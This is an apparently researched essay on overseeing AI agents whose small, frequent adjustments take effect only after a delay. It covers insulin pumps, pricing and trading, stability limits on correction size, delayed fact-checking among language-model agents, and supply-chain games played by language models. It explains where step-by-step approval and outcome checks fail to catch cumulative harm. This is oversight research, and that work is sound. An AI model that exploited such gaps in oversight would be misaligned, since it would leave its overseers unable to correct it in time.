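# Oversight of AI agents that make repeated small adjustments with delayed feedback

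## What the problem is and the terms it needs

An automated insulin pump adjusts its insulin delivery every five minutes. A sensor under the skin measures the wearer's glucose level, an algorithm compares the reading with a target, and the pump delivers a little more or a little less. ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, compared five such systems and found that all five adjust at this rate, or 288 times a day. The insulin acts much more slowly. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, the effect of rapid-acting insulin peaks after roughly 90 minutes and may last up to eight hours. The pump therefore makes about 18 more adjustments before a dose reaches its peak effect, and may make as many as 96 before the dose wears off.

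In many automated processes, software repeatedly makes small changes to a price, an order or a machine setting, and the result of each change appears only after the software has made many more. Overseeing such a process means keeping the ability to correct it in time, which is harder than the small size of the changes suggests.

### Agents, loops and limits

The *agent* is whatever chooses the adjustments: a fixed algorithm, a policy learned from data, or a language model. Foster (2026) defines agents more narrowly in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasting an automated trading system, which carries out a policy that people wrote beforehand, with a language-model agent, which decides what to do as it goes, based on a goal, its observations and its memory. The difference matters for testing, because engineers can examine a fixed rule before it runs, but feedback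 is delayed for both kinds of system. The *overseer* is the person or organisation that can limit, pause, reverse or replace the agent. For a pump, the overseers are the wearer and the clinician.

In a *closed loop*, measured results feed back into the next adjustment without a person approving each one. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) uses the term more broadly, for any two systems that influence each other in a cycle, and warns that feedback can itself create oscillation or runaway behaviour. In an *open loop*, the agent chooses all its actions at the start. Some language-model systems work this way. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of HuggingGPT, which plans its whole sequence of tasks from the user's first request and takes in no results along the way. Such a system avoids reacting to outdated measurements but cannot correct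 its mistakes.

In a closed loop, the agent responds to the error, which is the gap between the measured value and the desired one. The *gain* is the size of the correction per unit of observed error. A pump that adds 0.2 units of insulin an hour for every 10 mg/dL above target has twice the gain of a pump that adds 0.1. A higher gain usually closes the gap sooner when results come back at once, but when they come back late it makes overshoot more likely. Overshoot is movement past the target because the corrections went on for too long. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat turns the heater off a little before the room reaches the set temperature, because some of the heat is still on its way. Alves Neto (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* that even a small delay can destabilise an otherwise stable loop.

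*Operating limits* are bounds on single adjustments, on their total or on their rate, and something outside the agent's own reasoning has to enforce them. A bound on single adjustments does not bound the total. For example, the algorithm in the Omnipod 5 insulin pump can raise delivery to four times the patient's baseline rate. A pump with only that limit could deliver four hours' worth of baseline insulin in one hour, through twelve adjustments that each stayed within it. The US FDA's guidance for makers of such devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), mentions both a maximum rate and a cumulative amount over time.

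A *fallback mode* is the simpler behaviour a system switches to when someone stops the agent or when its inputs become unreliable. For example, the t:slim X2, one of the pumps in the ADCES comparison, returns to a pre-programmed rate after 20 minutes without sensor data.

A *proxy measure* is an early measurement that stands in for an outcome nobody knows yet. For example, glucose readings stand in for the health of a patient's eyes and kidneys years from now, and a week's sales stand in for whether customers will stay.

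Three fields supply most of the evidence on loops like these.

- **Insulin.** Automated insulin delivery joins a glucose sensor, a pump and a dosing algorithm for people with diabetes. Researchers have measured its delays closely, so it shows what oversight can look like when the overseer roughly knows how long to wait.
- **Pricing.** In algorithmic pricing, software sets the prices of goods, rooms or flights and revises them as sales figures and rivals' prices come in. The harm that worries regulators is a general rise in prices, which need not be visible in any one of them.
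- **Trading.** In automated trading, programs place and cancel orders on an exchange, often much faster than a person could read them. Losses can build up within minutes, so exchanges and firms rely on automatic stops.

### Four delays

At least four delays matter in a feedback loop, and they call for different remedies, though people often speak of "the delay" as if there were only one.

| Interval | Insulin | Pricing | Trading |
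|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect: before the action does anything | Insulin has to pass from under the skin into the blood and act | Customers have to see the new price | The order has to reach the exchange and find a counterparty |
| Time to measurement: before the effect shows in the data | The sensor lags behind the blood | Sales have to stand out from ordinary variation | The order's effect on the market has to stand out from everyone else's trades |
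| Time to outcome: before the final result is known | Years, for damage to organs | Months, for lost customers or a changed market | Until the firm closes the position |
| Time to response: before the overseer acts | The wearer has to notice an alarm and treat the problem | A manager has to read a report and change the rule | Staff have to recognise the fault and halt the program |

The *feedback delay* is the time from an adjustment until someone can measure its effect. It includes both the time the effect takes to appear and the time it then takes to measure. Both are substantial in the insulin loop. The sensor reads the fluid between the cells rather than the blood, and *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* notes that the resulting lag matters most when glucose is changing fast, after a meal or during exercise.

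Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has formal versions of these two parts. In Alves Neto's notation, an agent with an observation delay τₒ sees at time *t* the state *s* from time *t* − τₒ. With an action delay τₐ, the next state depends on the action the agent chose at time *t* − τₐ. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) adds the agent's own computing time and, citing earlier work, treats only the sum of the three as relevant to the agent's decision. This makes sense for the agent because, whether the reading is an hour old or the dose takes an hour to act, the agent can't yet see the effects of the last hour's actions.

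The parts of the delay matter differently to an overseer because only some can be shortened. An engineer can fit a faster sensor, but nobody can make a customer decide sooner whether to come back. The FDA guidance also separates them, listing delay in the patient's response to a drug among the patient hazards and latency in the components among the device hazards. Some of the formal work also gives less attention to delay in the final outcome. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), a study of several agents learning together, names reward delay as a standard third type beside observation and action delay but leaves it out of the analysis.

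An overseer most needs to know the *unverified period*, which is the feedback delay plus the time needed to detect a problem and respond to it. Its length depends on what the overseer measures. For a clinician who looks only at glucose readings, the unverified period is hours for glucose but years for anything the readings fail to capture.

### Counting the delay in adjustments

It is more useful to compare loops by how many adjustments the agent makes before anyone can correct the first than by hours or minutes. If the unverified period has length *U* and the agent makes an adjustment every *h*, this number is about *N* = *U*/*h*. If a trading program sends a hundred orders a second and its operators need one minute to see and stop a fault, *N* is 6,000. A shop that revises its prices once a week and needs a week to judge the result has an *N* of one. A minute is therefore a long delay for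 the trading program, even though a week is a short one for the shop. The week would no longer be short if the shop repriced every quarter of an hour, because *N* would then be 672.

So a loop can become harder to oversee even if the delay stays the same. The FDA guidance describes a clinical study in which staff adjust an infusion once an hour according to a fixed table, and a device that applies the same table more often. The agency tells manufacturers to consider how the faster updating affects safety. If the device updates every five minutes, *N* is twelve times larger, with the same drug and the same patients. The device may not be more dangerous, since smaller steps could offset the larger number, but the hourly study is not enough to determine whether it is.

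For language-model agents, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called control lag. This is the number of steps between when the software around the model detects an anomaly, such as a failed tool call, and when a correction reaches the model. In between, the model keeps acting on a corrupted state. Control lag leaves out the time before the fault is detected, which is probably the larger part of the delay in slow loops.

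### The central argument

The case for treating these loops as a distinct problem of oversight has four premises.

1. Each adjustment looks acceptable on its own.
2. Its result comes late.
3. The agent makes more adjustments in the meantime. They respond to the same outdated measurement or follow the same mistaken rule, so they tend to push the same way.
4. Their effects add up.

If all four hold, approving steps one at a time is not enough. The reviewer sees a change of a permitted size and has no reason to refuse it, because the harm comes from the adjustments combined. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) similarly found that people who saw only a language-model agent's next action often approved requests that broke the user's original instructions. Waiting for outcomes is not enough either. By the time the first result is in,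 the agent has made *N* more adjustments, some of which will still take effect even if the agent is stopped.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, a post about training AI systems, estimates that the damage a system can do before it is retrained is on the order of ρ × *k*. Here ρ is a bound on how much any single decision can matter, and *k* is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before its trainers can use the results of the first. If each adjustment can cost at most one dollar, a latency of 96 puts about 96 dollars at risk, and a latency of 6,000 puts about 6,000 dollars at risk. Halving either ρ or the latency halves the estimate.

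Christiano mostly draws a hopeful conclusion from this. If ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake, the trainers can keep retraining the system on actual outcomes, and the losses from its mistakes stay tolerable. Under favourable mathematical conditions, the accumulated loss grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. Yet he allows in the same post that a world in which every change is small could still go badly wrong, deteriorating "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. The outcome depends on whether anybody can tell, *k* steps later, that a decision was poor. Christiano grants that for some decisions no feedback arrives for years.

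The bound ρ must also cover decisions made from whatever state earlier decisions have produced. A slightly large dose of insulin has little effect at a normal glucose level, but much more when twenty such doses are still acting. Estimating ρ from one adjustment at a normal starting point will therefore set it too low, and premise 1 makes this mistake more likely.

### Where the argument fails

Some streams of small decisions avoid this problem because their errors are independent and largely cancel. If each of 96 adjustments is off by one unit in a random direction, the total is typically off by about 10 units (the square root of 96), compared with 96 units if all the errors are in the same direction. An overseer of unrelated decisions can therefore wait for feedback and judge them by their average. But it is hard to know that the decisions are unrelated, since one faulty sensor or one wrong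 assumption in the code is enough to push all the errors in the same direction.

The argument also fails if an operator can restore an old setting in a second and nothing of consequence has happened in the meantime, because a long run of wrong adjustments then does little harm. Insulin dosing is near the other extreme, since a pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot take back what it has delivered. Pricing is somewhere in between, because a shop can restore yesterday's price at once but cannot recover the sales it lost today.

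When adjustments are few, the overseer can wait for each result. A doctor who changes a dose once a month, and tests the patient's blood before changing it again, does not need special oversight methods. Slowing the agent down is therefore nearly always an option, but it sacrifices the benefits of fast adjustments. For example, an insulin pump that waited eight hours between changes would be useless at mealtimes.

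### Two neighbouring problems

A single high-stakes action, such as deleting a company's database or sending a very large payment, is a different problem. In Christiano's terms, ρ is large, and the action does harm even if *k* is one. A reviewer can, at least in principle, see the danger in that one step, so requiring a person's approval beforehand can be worth the interruption. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are difficult to reverse. A stream of small adjustments has no obvious point for such a review, so the overseer has to create one, for instance by requiring review whenever the running total of adjustments passes a set amount.

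Long tasks with a clear end are more similar to this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble over repeated interactions. Each task in the paper comes with a test of the final state, such as whether the agent has copied the repository and started the server. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated by a language model, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between error and visible symptom was 67% of the run. Both problems therefore involve discovering errors late. But a failed task stops, and somebody can mark it as failed. An insulin pump or a pricing program has no final state to test, and it keeps adjusting while its overseer is still working out whether last week's adjustments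 worked.

Restarting an agent also often fails to fix the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the point before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its external actions, such as payments. The two problems can occur together. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which language models ran a simulated vending business, where they had to order stock and wait for deliveries. Every model tested had runs that went off course because of misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders or repeated loops.

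## How delay limits the size of a safe correction

An agent that works from an old measurement can correct the same error several times. Suppose the water in a tank stands 10 cm above its target, and a program adjusts the level every hour using a reading that is two hours old. The program drains 8 cm. The next two hourly readings still show 10 cm too much because they date from before the draining, so the program drains another 8 cm after each one. When the first correction shows in the reading, the tank is 14 cm too low.

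Draining less each hour would have prevented this. The largest safe amount depends on the delay, and for a simple loop it can be calculated exactly.

### The simplest model

Let x(t) be the error at step t, β the gain and δ the delay in steps. At each step the agent removes a fraction β of the error in its latest reading, which is δ steps old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − βx(t−δ)

Without a delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − β, where β is the gain. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step. A gain between 1 and 2 overshoots at every step, but by less each time. At a gain of 2, an error of 10 alternates between −10 and 10 without shrinking, so 2 is the stability limit.

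To find the limit with a delay, look for errors that change by the same factor z at every step, so that x(t) = z^t. Putting this into the model gives

z^(δ+1) − z^δ + β = 0

Some solutions are complex numbers, which represent oscillations. The error dies away if every solution has a size below 1. At the stability limit, one pair of solutions has a size of exactly 1 and describes an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks, moving through its cycle by an angle θ at each step. Now rewrite the equation as β = z^δ(1 − z). The two sides must have the same size, which gives β = 2 sin(θ/2). They must also point in the same direction in the complex plane, and the smallest angle at which they do is θ = π/(2δ+1). The limit is therefore

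β = 2 sin(π/(4δ+2))

The error dies away for any positive gain below this value and grows for any gain above it. In *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, Matsunaga credits this decades-old result to Levin and Kuruklis and writes it with a cosine instead of a sine.

| Delay δ (steps) | Largest stable gain | Largest gain without overshoot | Length of one cycle at the stability limit (steps) |
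|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.148 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.067 | 22 |
| 12 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 50 |

The third column is calculated as δ^δ/(δ+1)^(δ+1) and applies to an error that was constant before the agent began adjusting. Avoiding overshoot altogether requires a much smaller gain than avoiding instability.

For longer delays, the stability limit is close to π/(2δ+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the limit. The loop starts to overshoot when the corrections an agent makes during one delay add up to a little over a third of the observed error, and it becomes unstable when they add up to about one and a half times that error.

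If the feedback delay stays the same, the limit on gain falls when an agent adjusts more often. Suppose a dose takes an hour to show its effect. An agent that adjusts once an hour has a δ of 1 and is stable at a gain of 0.5. If it adjusts every five minutes, δ is 12, and a gain of 0.5 is four times the limit for stability. The FDA's advice about applying an hourly dosing table more often concerns this kind of change.

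### Two runs

In both runs below, the delay is two steps and the error has been 10 for some time. The runs differ only in their gain.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at β = 0.8 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |
| Error at β = 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A gain of 0.8 exceeds the limit of 0.618, so the swings grow. After peaking at 21.5, the error falls to −32 at step 13. With a gain of 0.2, the error dips to about −0.4 and then settles.

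At step 6 the tank is only 0.4 cm off target in both runs. In the first run, the agent's reading dates from step 4, when the tank was 15.6 cm too low, so the agent adds 12.5 cm to a tank that needs none. An overseer can't distinguish a stable loop from an unstable one by checking only the current level. They need several readings covering at least one full cycle, which takes about ten steps at this delay and about fifty at a delay of twelve steps.

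### The same limit in neural-network training

The best evidence that this crude model's limit holds elsewhere comes from machine learning, where engineers can set the delay. When they split the training of a neural network across many computers, each computer calculates a correction to the network's weights, but other computers change the weights before that correction arrives. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, showed that close to a solution the expected error follows the same equation, with the gain β equal to the learning rate (the size of each training step) multiplied by the curvature of the function that training minimises. They trained an image classifier until it settled, introduced a delay, and tested which learning rates drove the network away from its solution. The largest rate that kept it there was inversely proportional to the delay, as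 the formula predicts.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, proved that the limit stays the same when bounded noise disturbs every correction. In one of their simulations, a gain of 0.2 caused divergence at a delay of ten steps, where the limit is 0.149.

Something similar, though less exact, happens when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on answers that an older version of the model produced. *Staleness* is the age of those answers, counted in updates. In *GAC* (2026), training at a staleness of 8 went well until about step 220 and then collapsed. The collapse came around step 150 at a staleness of 16, and around step 130 at 32. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) varied the number of updates between synchronisations and found that the largest stable learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. A lower rate sometimes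 only postponed the collapse, so a long stretch of improving scores in a trial period does not prove that a system is stable enough to approve.

Short delays can be harmless, though. In the training system that *DORA* (2026) describes, answers that were one update old passed about as often as fresh ones on problems of equal difficulty. Their overall pass rate was lower, at 55.6% against 58.9%, but they were longer and tended to come from harder problems. The model was improving by about 0.1 percentage points per update, so using data three updates old could lower the pass rate by at most about a third of a point.

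### What the model leaves out

In the model, the whole effect of a correction arrives at once, but many real effects, like that of an insulin dose, are spread over time. Spreading can raise the limit. If half of each correction acts with a delay of one step and half with a delay of three, the average delay is still two steps, but the limit rises from 0.618 to about 0.76. But a long tail raises the average delay, so a designer who counts only the time to the peak effect may choose too large a gain.

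This analysis also leaves out noise. Bounded noise doesn't change the limit, but it makes a loop near the limit perform much worse, because every random disturbance starts an oscillation that fades slowly.

Real equipment also has a maximum output. If a valve can move only 5 cm of water an hour, the tank's level will keep swinging, but the swings can't grow for ever. An oversight rule can be limited in a similar way. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a threshold that tightens whenever losses exceed a tolerated rate, with each loss moving it by a limited amount. If losses take up to D rounds to come in, the delay adds only D/(t+1) to the guaranteed limit on average loss after t rounds. With a delay of 12 rounds, the added amount is 3 after three rounds, 1 after 11 rounds and about 0.01 after 1,200 rounds. The guarantee therefore covers the long-run average but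 gives little protection at the start.

Finally, the model treats β as fixed and known. In practice, β is the agent's gain multiplied by the strength of the effect, which can change. With a delay of two steps, a gain of 0.5 is safe until each correction starts to work 50% more strongly than expected, which raises β to 0.75. The gain may change too. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which a conventional controller acts every few milliseconds while a language model resets the controller's parameters every few seconds or minutes. Because the language model takes time to compute those parameters, they are based on an outdated state. The survey's condition for stability is that the fast loop can absorb disturbances and the language model's error is bounded. Even then, the loop is only guaranteed to stay within some distance of its target, and that distance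 grows with the language model's error and the time between parameter updates.

### Acting on a forecast

An agent could compensate for old readings by estimating the current one. The Smith predictor, which dates from 1957, does this by using a model of the process to add the effects of recent corrections to the latest measurement. In the tank, the program takes the two-hour-old reading of 10 cm, subtracts the 8 cm it has drained since, and acts on an estimate of 2 cm. With a gain of 0.8, the errors are now 10, 2, 0.4 and 0.08 cm. The delay is no longer part of the feedback loop, so the limit on the gain is 2 again.

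This benefit depends on the forecast using the correct delay. Suppose the program treats the two-hour-old reading as one hour old and therefore subtracts only its latest correction. The largest stable gain then falls from 2 to 0.667, only slightly above the 0.618 possible with no forecast. The limit is also 0.667 if the program treats the reading as three hours old. In both cases, a gain of 0.8, which worked well with the correct delay, makes the errors grow.

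Grimholt and Skogestad, in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, found the same weakness in continuous processes. One of their tightly tuned predictors, which assumed a delay of 1, became unstable if the true delay was between 0.34 and 0.55, between 1.48 and 1.85, or above 2.38. An ordinary controller has trouble only when the delay is longer than expected. They advised against using the predictor and questioned its value even when the delay is known. It performed 11% better than an ordinary controller on a process that consists only of delay, when both were equally tolerant of modelling errors. For the other processes they tested, a well-tuned ordinary controller that also responds to the error's rate of change did better.

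Errors in the rest of the model can also destabilise the loop. In *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties*, Hajdu and Insperger (2014) found that for a system that oscillates without friction, even the slightest overestimate of one parameter could cause instability, whereas a slight underestimate did not. A little damping removed this extreme sensitivity, but the range of usable gains still shrank sharply as the overestimate rose from 10% to 12%.

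A forecast also misses whatever happened outside the agent's control since the last reading. If rain adds 1 cm to the tank every hour, the forecast is always 2 cm too low. Grimholt and Skogestad left out processes that accumulate their inputs in this way because the original Smith predictor does not work for them. This is a drawback in many loops where small adjustments add up. It is still useful to track corrections whose effects are still to come in a simpler form, as an insulin pump does when it estimates "insulin on board".

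### Responding less when the effect is uncertain

An agent that can't trust its forecast can make smaller corrections. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the economist William Brainard worked out how much smaller they should be when a policymaker does not know exactly how strongly a policy will act.

Let e be the error and r the size of the correction. One unit of correction has an uncertain effect with mean m and variance V. The expected squared error after the correction is (e − mr)² + Vr². The first term is the expected miss, and the second is the uncertainty that the correction itself introduces, which grows with the square of its size. The sum is smallest when

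r = (e/m) × m²/(m² + V)

If the effect were certain, the best correction would be e/m, so the fraction m²/(m² + V) is the share of this full correction that the policymaker should make. For example, take an error of 10, a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, and the best correction is 8. The policymaker expects this correction to miss the target by 2, but its expected squared error is 20, compared with 25 for the full correction. Only uncertainty about the effect justifies the smaller correction, so a policymaker who knows the effect but is unsure about the size of the error should correct the best estimate of the error in full.

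Brainard's rule covers a single decision whose result arrives at once, so it does not protect against delay. The gain in this example is 0.8, the same gain that made the tank unstable at a delay of two steps, so an agent could follow the rule perfectly and still be unstable. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the rule to repeated decisions and finds that gradual adjustment is optimal there too, but an agent with delayed measurements has to check the stability limit separately.

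The rule can also fail when the people affected foresee the agent's caution. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) shows this for central banks, which often cite Brainard to explain why they change interest rates slowly. Suppose inflation is about to fall and firms know that the bank will respond only partly. They then expect low inflation, which pushes inflation down further, and the bank has to cut rates again. In the paper's simplest model, the bank ends up cutting by the full amount and still misses its target by more. With a fraction of 0.8, a surprise shock leaves 20% of the original disturbance to inflation uncorrected, while a shock that firms foresaw leaves 25%. This mechanism doesn't arise with a water tank or a patient's blood, but it could matter in pricing and trading, where customers and rival programs adapt to an agent's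 behavior.

A stronger response is sometimes better under uncertainty. Dupraz and colleagues cite several studies in which policymakers who were unsure how long inflation would persist did better by acting more forcefully.

### The cost of small corrections

Smaller corrections take longer to remove a real error. In the tank, a gain of 0.05 is stable and never overshoots, but the error needs about 40 steps to fall below 1, compared with 6 steps at a gain of 0.2. The size of the error, summed over every step, is 170 at the smaller gain and 24 at the larger. A steady disturbance leaves a permanent error. If rain adds 1 cm an hour, the error settles at 1/β, which is 5 cm at a gain of 0.2 and 20 cm at a gain of 0.05. For a person with diabetes, the lasting error is high blood sugar, which the pump is meant to prevent.

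Central bankers have made this objection themselves. At the Jackson Hole conference in August 2022, with inflation high, Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank called for forceful action and warned against retreating at the first sign of relief (Bloomberg, *Schnabel Says Forceful Action Needed to Prove ECB Determination*). Yang and colleagues also saw a problem in dividing the training step by the delay, because the steps become very small.

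The smallest gain is therefore not the safest. Giladi and colleagues got their lowest error rates at learning rates somewhat below the stability limit, not far below it. One way to avoid the trade-off is to base the size of the correction on the age of the data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) does this in language-model training, where some data are much older than others. It tightens the limit on an update only as the data get older, because a tight limit on every update would slow learning from the mostly reliable data, and a loose one would give the oldest data too much influence.

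Another option is to make one large correction and wait. If the program in the tank drains 80% of the error and then does nothing until the result shows in its reading, it acts every third hour, always on up-to-date information. The hourly errors are 2, 2, 2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and so on, for a total of 7.5, less than a third of the total for small hourly corrections. This works as long as the agent knows roughly how strong its corrections are and nothing else disturbs the tank while it waits.

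Shortening the delay always helps. Cutting it from two steps to one raises the stability limit from 0.618 to 1, so the agent can correct faster with the same margin of safety.

### Delayed fact-checking among language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents often rely on a verifier, another agent that checks claims and sends back corrections. The others keep talking while it checks, so its corrections arrive late. In *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Itkin (2026) asked whether this delay could destabilise the group.

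Itkin represents each agent's belief as a number and its error as the distance from the truth. Some agents always hold the true value. The others move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and a verifier also pushes them towards the truth, using their beliefs from δ rounds ago. The network then separates into independent parts, each following a recurrence like the one for the tank, except that discussion with the truthful agents also shrinks the error a little each round. As this effect becomes negligible, the limit on the verifier's gain approaches 2 sin(π/(4δ+2)). In a simulation that capped the strength of the verifier's push, oscillations began within about 2% of the predicted limit at delays of one, two and three rounds.

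In the first experiment, groups of real language-model agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions while a separate program, which knew the answers, calculated corrections. The program took each agent's current estimate, subtracted half of the error from an earlier round, and told the agent to follow the result along with its peers' estimates. This gain of 0.5 is stable without a lag, but the largest stable gain at a lag of five rounds is 0.285. Itkin measured how much the signed error (positive when estimates are too high, negative when too low) varied over a run. In five of the six models, it varied significantly more with the lag than without it. In Qwen3.6-35B, for example, the standard deviation rose from 0.055 to 0.265. In those five models, at least 96% of the runs with the lag swung clearly to both sides of the truth, compared with at most 4% without it. The sixth model,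 Mistral-Nemo, showed the same tendency more weakly.

This shows that language models can pass on an unstable correction calculated by somebody else. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary fact-checking, because the agents were given the correction rule and told to obey it. Itkin also calls the comparison exploratory. The original plan was to analyse only runs in which the estimates moved substantially, which would have left two of the models with no usable runs at the short lag.

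The second experiment was closer to real use. Three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four peers that always gave wrong answers, and a language model checked the agents' answers either immediately or after a lag of five rounds. Itkin tested whether the share of wrong answers fluctuated more with the longer lag. But the agents often declined to answer, and a refusal is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how these gaps are filled, the average change in fluctuation could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21 on one set of questions and from −0.14 to +0.13 on the other, so the lag could have made the group more or less steady. In a later analysis that counted refusals separately, agents declined about 1.2 percentage points less often with the longer lag on one set of questions, with no clear change in how often they were right.

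Neither experiment establishes that deployed groups of agents are unstable, and fact-checking may overshoot less than dosing. A dose can be too high or too low, so repeated corrections can carry it past the target, but an answer that is simply right or wrong can't be corrected past right. Itkin shows that if an error can't fall below zero and nothing keeps adding to it, even a delayed correction brings it to zero without oscillation. With a constant source of new errors, such as peers that keep repeating a falsehood, the error can still rise and fall in cycles.

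## Counting the effects that have not yet appeared

A *pending effect* is the effect of past adjustments that has not yet appeared in the measurements. The program in the water tank example overshot because it ignored pending effects. A ledger of the adjustments still due to take effect is a simpler remedy than a full forecast. Before making each new correction, the agent subtracts the pending effects of the adjustments in the ledger from the change it needs.

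Different fields have different terms for effects that have not yet appeared. *Insulin on board* is insulin that a pump has delivered but that has not yet acted. In a supply chain, the *supply line* is the stock a company has ordered but not received. On an exchange, the pending effect is the quantity in unfilled orders. Suppose a trading program is meant to buy 1,000 shares, orders them, and checks its holdings before the order fills. It still owns no shares, so if it checks only its holdings, it will order another 1,000 and may end up with 2,000.

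| | What the agent measures | Pending effect | Main uncertainty | Can the agent withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Glucose | Insulin on board | How long the insulin acts | No |
| Stock | Goods on the shelf | Goods on order | When they arrive | Sometimes |
| Trading | Shares held | Unfilled orders | Whether they fill, and at what price | Usually, if the cancellation arrives in time |

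### Two doses of insulin

The figures in this example are illustrative, not dosing advice. Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the reading is 200, and the target is 100. Two units would close the gap. An hour after the person takes them, the reading is 190 because most of the insulin has yet to act.

An algorithm that ignores the pending insulin calculates that the current reading of 190 is 90 above the target and gives another 1.8 units. The two doses total 3.8 units, which should lower glucose by 190, from 200 to a predicted 10 mg/dL. Doctors already treat a level below 54 as serious. An algorithm that counts the pending insulin starts from the same reading, but includes the rest of the first dose's effect. That dose should lower glucose by 100 and has lowered it by only 10 so far, so the algorithm predicts a further drop of 90. This would bring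 glucose to the target of 100, so the algorithm gives no second dose.

The wearer needs this information too. Right after the mistaken second dose, the reading is still 190, which looks too high, but the doses already given will lower it by another 180. Stopping the pump then would not prevent the fall, so the wearer would have to eat sugar.

### The beer game

Much of the evidence on how people handle pending effects comes from the beer game, a classroom simulation that dates from around 1960. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship what they can, pay for leftover stock and unfilled orders, and decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. Orders and deliveries each take a week or two. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week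 for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. That single increase makes orders swing widely, and the swings grow further up the chain. This growth is called the *bullwhip effect*, and a common measure of it is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) traced the swings to the supply line. Players kept ordering because they did not fully count what they had already ordered. Sterman described their decisions with a simple rule:

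order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player counts. The average player had an α of 0.26. Their β was 0.34, so they counted only about a third of the goods on the way.

Suppose a player is 10 cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and nothing else disturbs the system. If β is 1, the extra orders add up to 10. If β is 0.34, they reach 11.7 before the player starts to cut back, and if β is 0, they reach 14.1. A single average player therefore overshoots by only about a sixth. The larger swings come from the chain, because each supplier treats its customer's inflated order as real demand and then adds its own error. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulated a chain in which all four companies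 follow the rule with Sterman's averages. The variance of the retailer's orders was 0.75 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the factory's orders was 3.76 times that of customer demand.

Operations researchers had identified four other reasons players might order erratically: forecasting from recent orders, ordering in batches, competing for scarce goods, and buying ahead of price changes. In 2006 Croson and Donohue removed all four. Every player knew the distribution of customer demand, nobody had to order in batches or ration stock, and prices stayed constant. As Joo and colleagues recount, the bullwhip effect remained, and Croson and Donohue traced part of it to the same failure to count the supply line. When they also let players see inventories along the whole chain, the effect shrank but did not disappear, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

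### Language models in the four seats

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language models. Each agent saw its own stock, its unfilled orders, the latest order from its customer, and its own last order and delivery. It replied with the number of cases to order. They compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in teams.

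The cheapest setup used a small Qwen model (Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text, Qwen2.5 3B in one of its tables), with shared data on customer demand and a cap on spending. Its average cost over 20 weeks was 652, about 80% below the students' average of 3,207. But a few teams with very high costs raised the students' average. The median team spent 1,735, which puts the saving at about 62%, and the best team spent 696, almost as little as the agents. Costs also depended heavily on the choice of model. With GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, running without help, costs were more than twice the students'.

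Average costs don't show how much the results varied. Long and colleagues ran each setup 30 times with the same demand, prompts and rules. The table gives costs for the 25-week game, in which the students' average cost was 6,739. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
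| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

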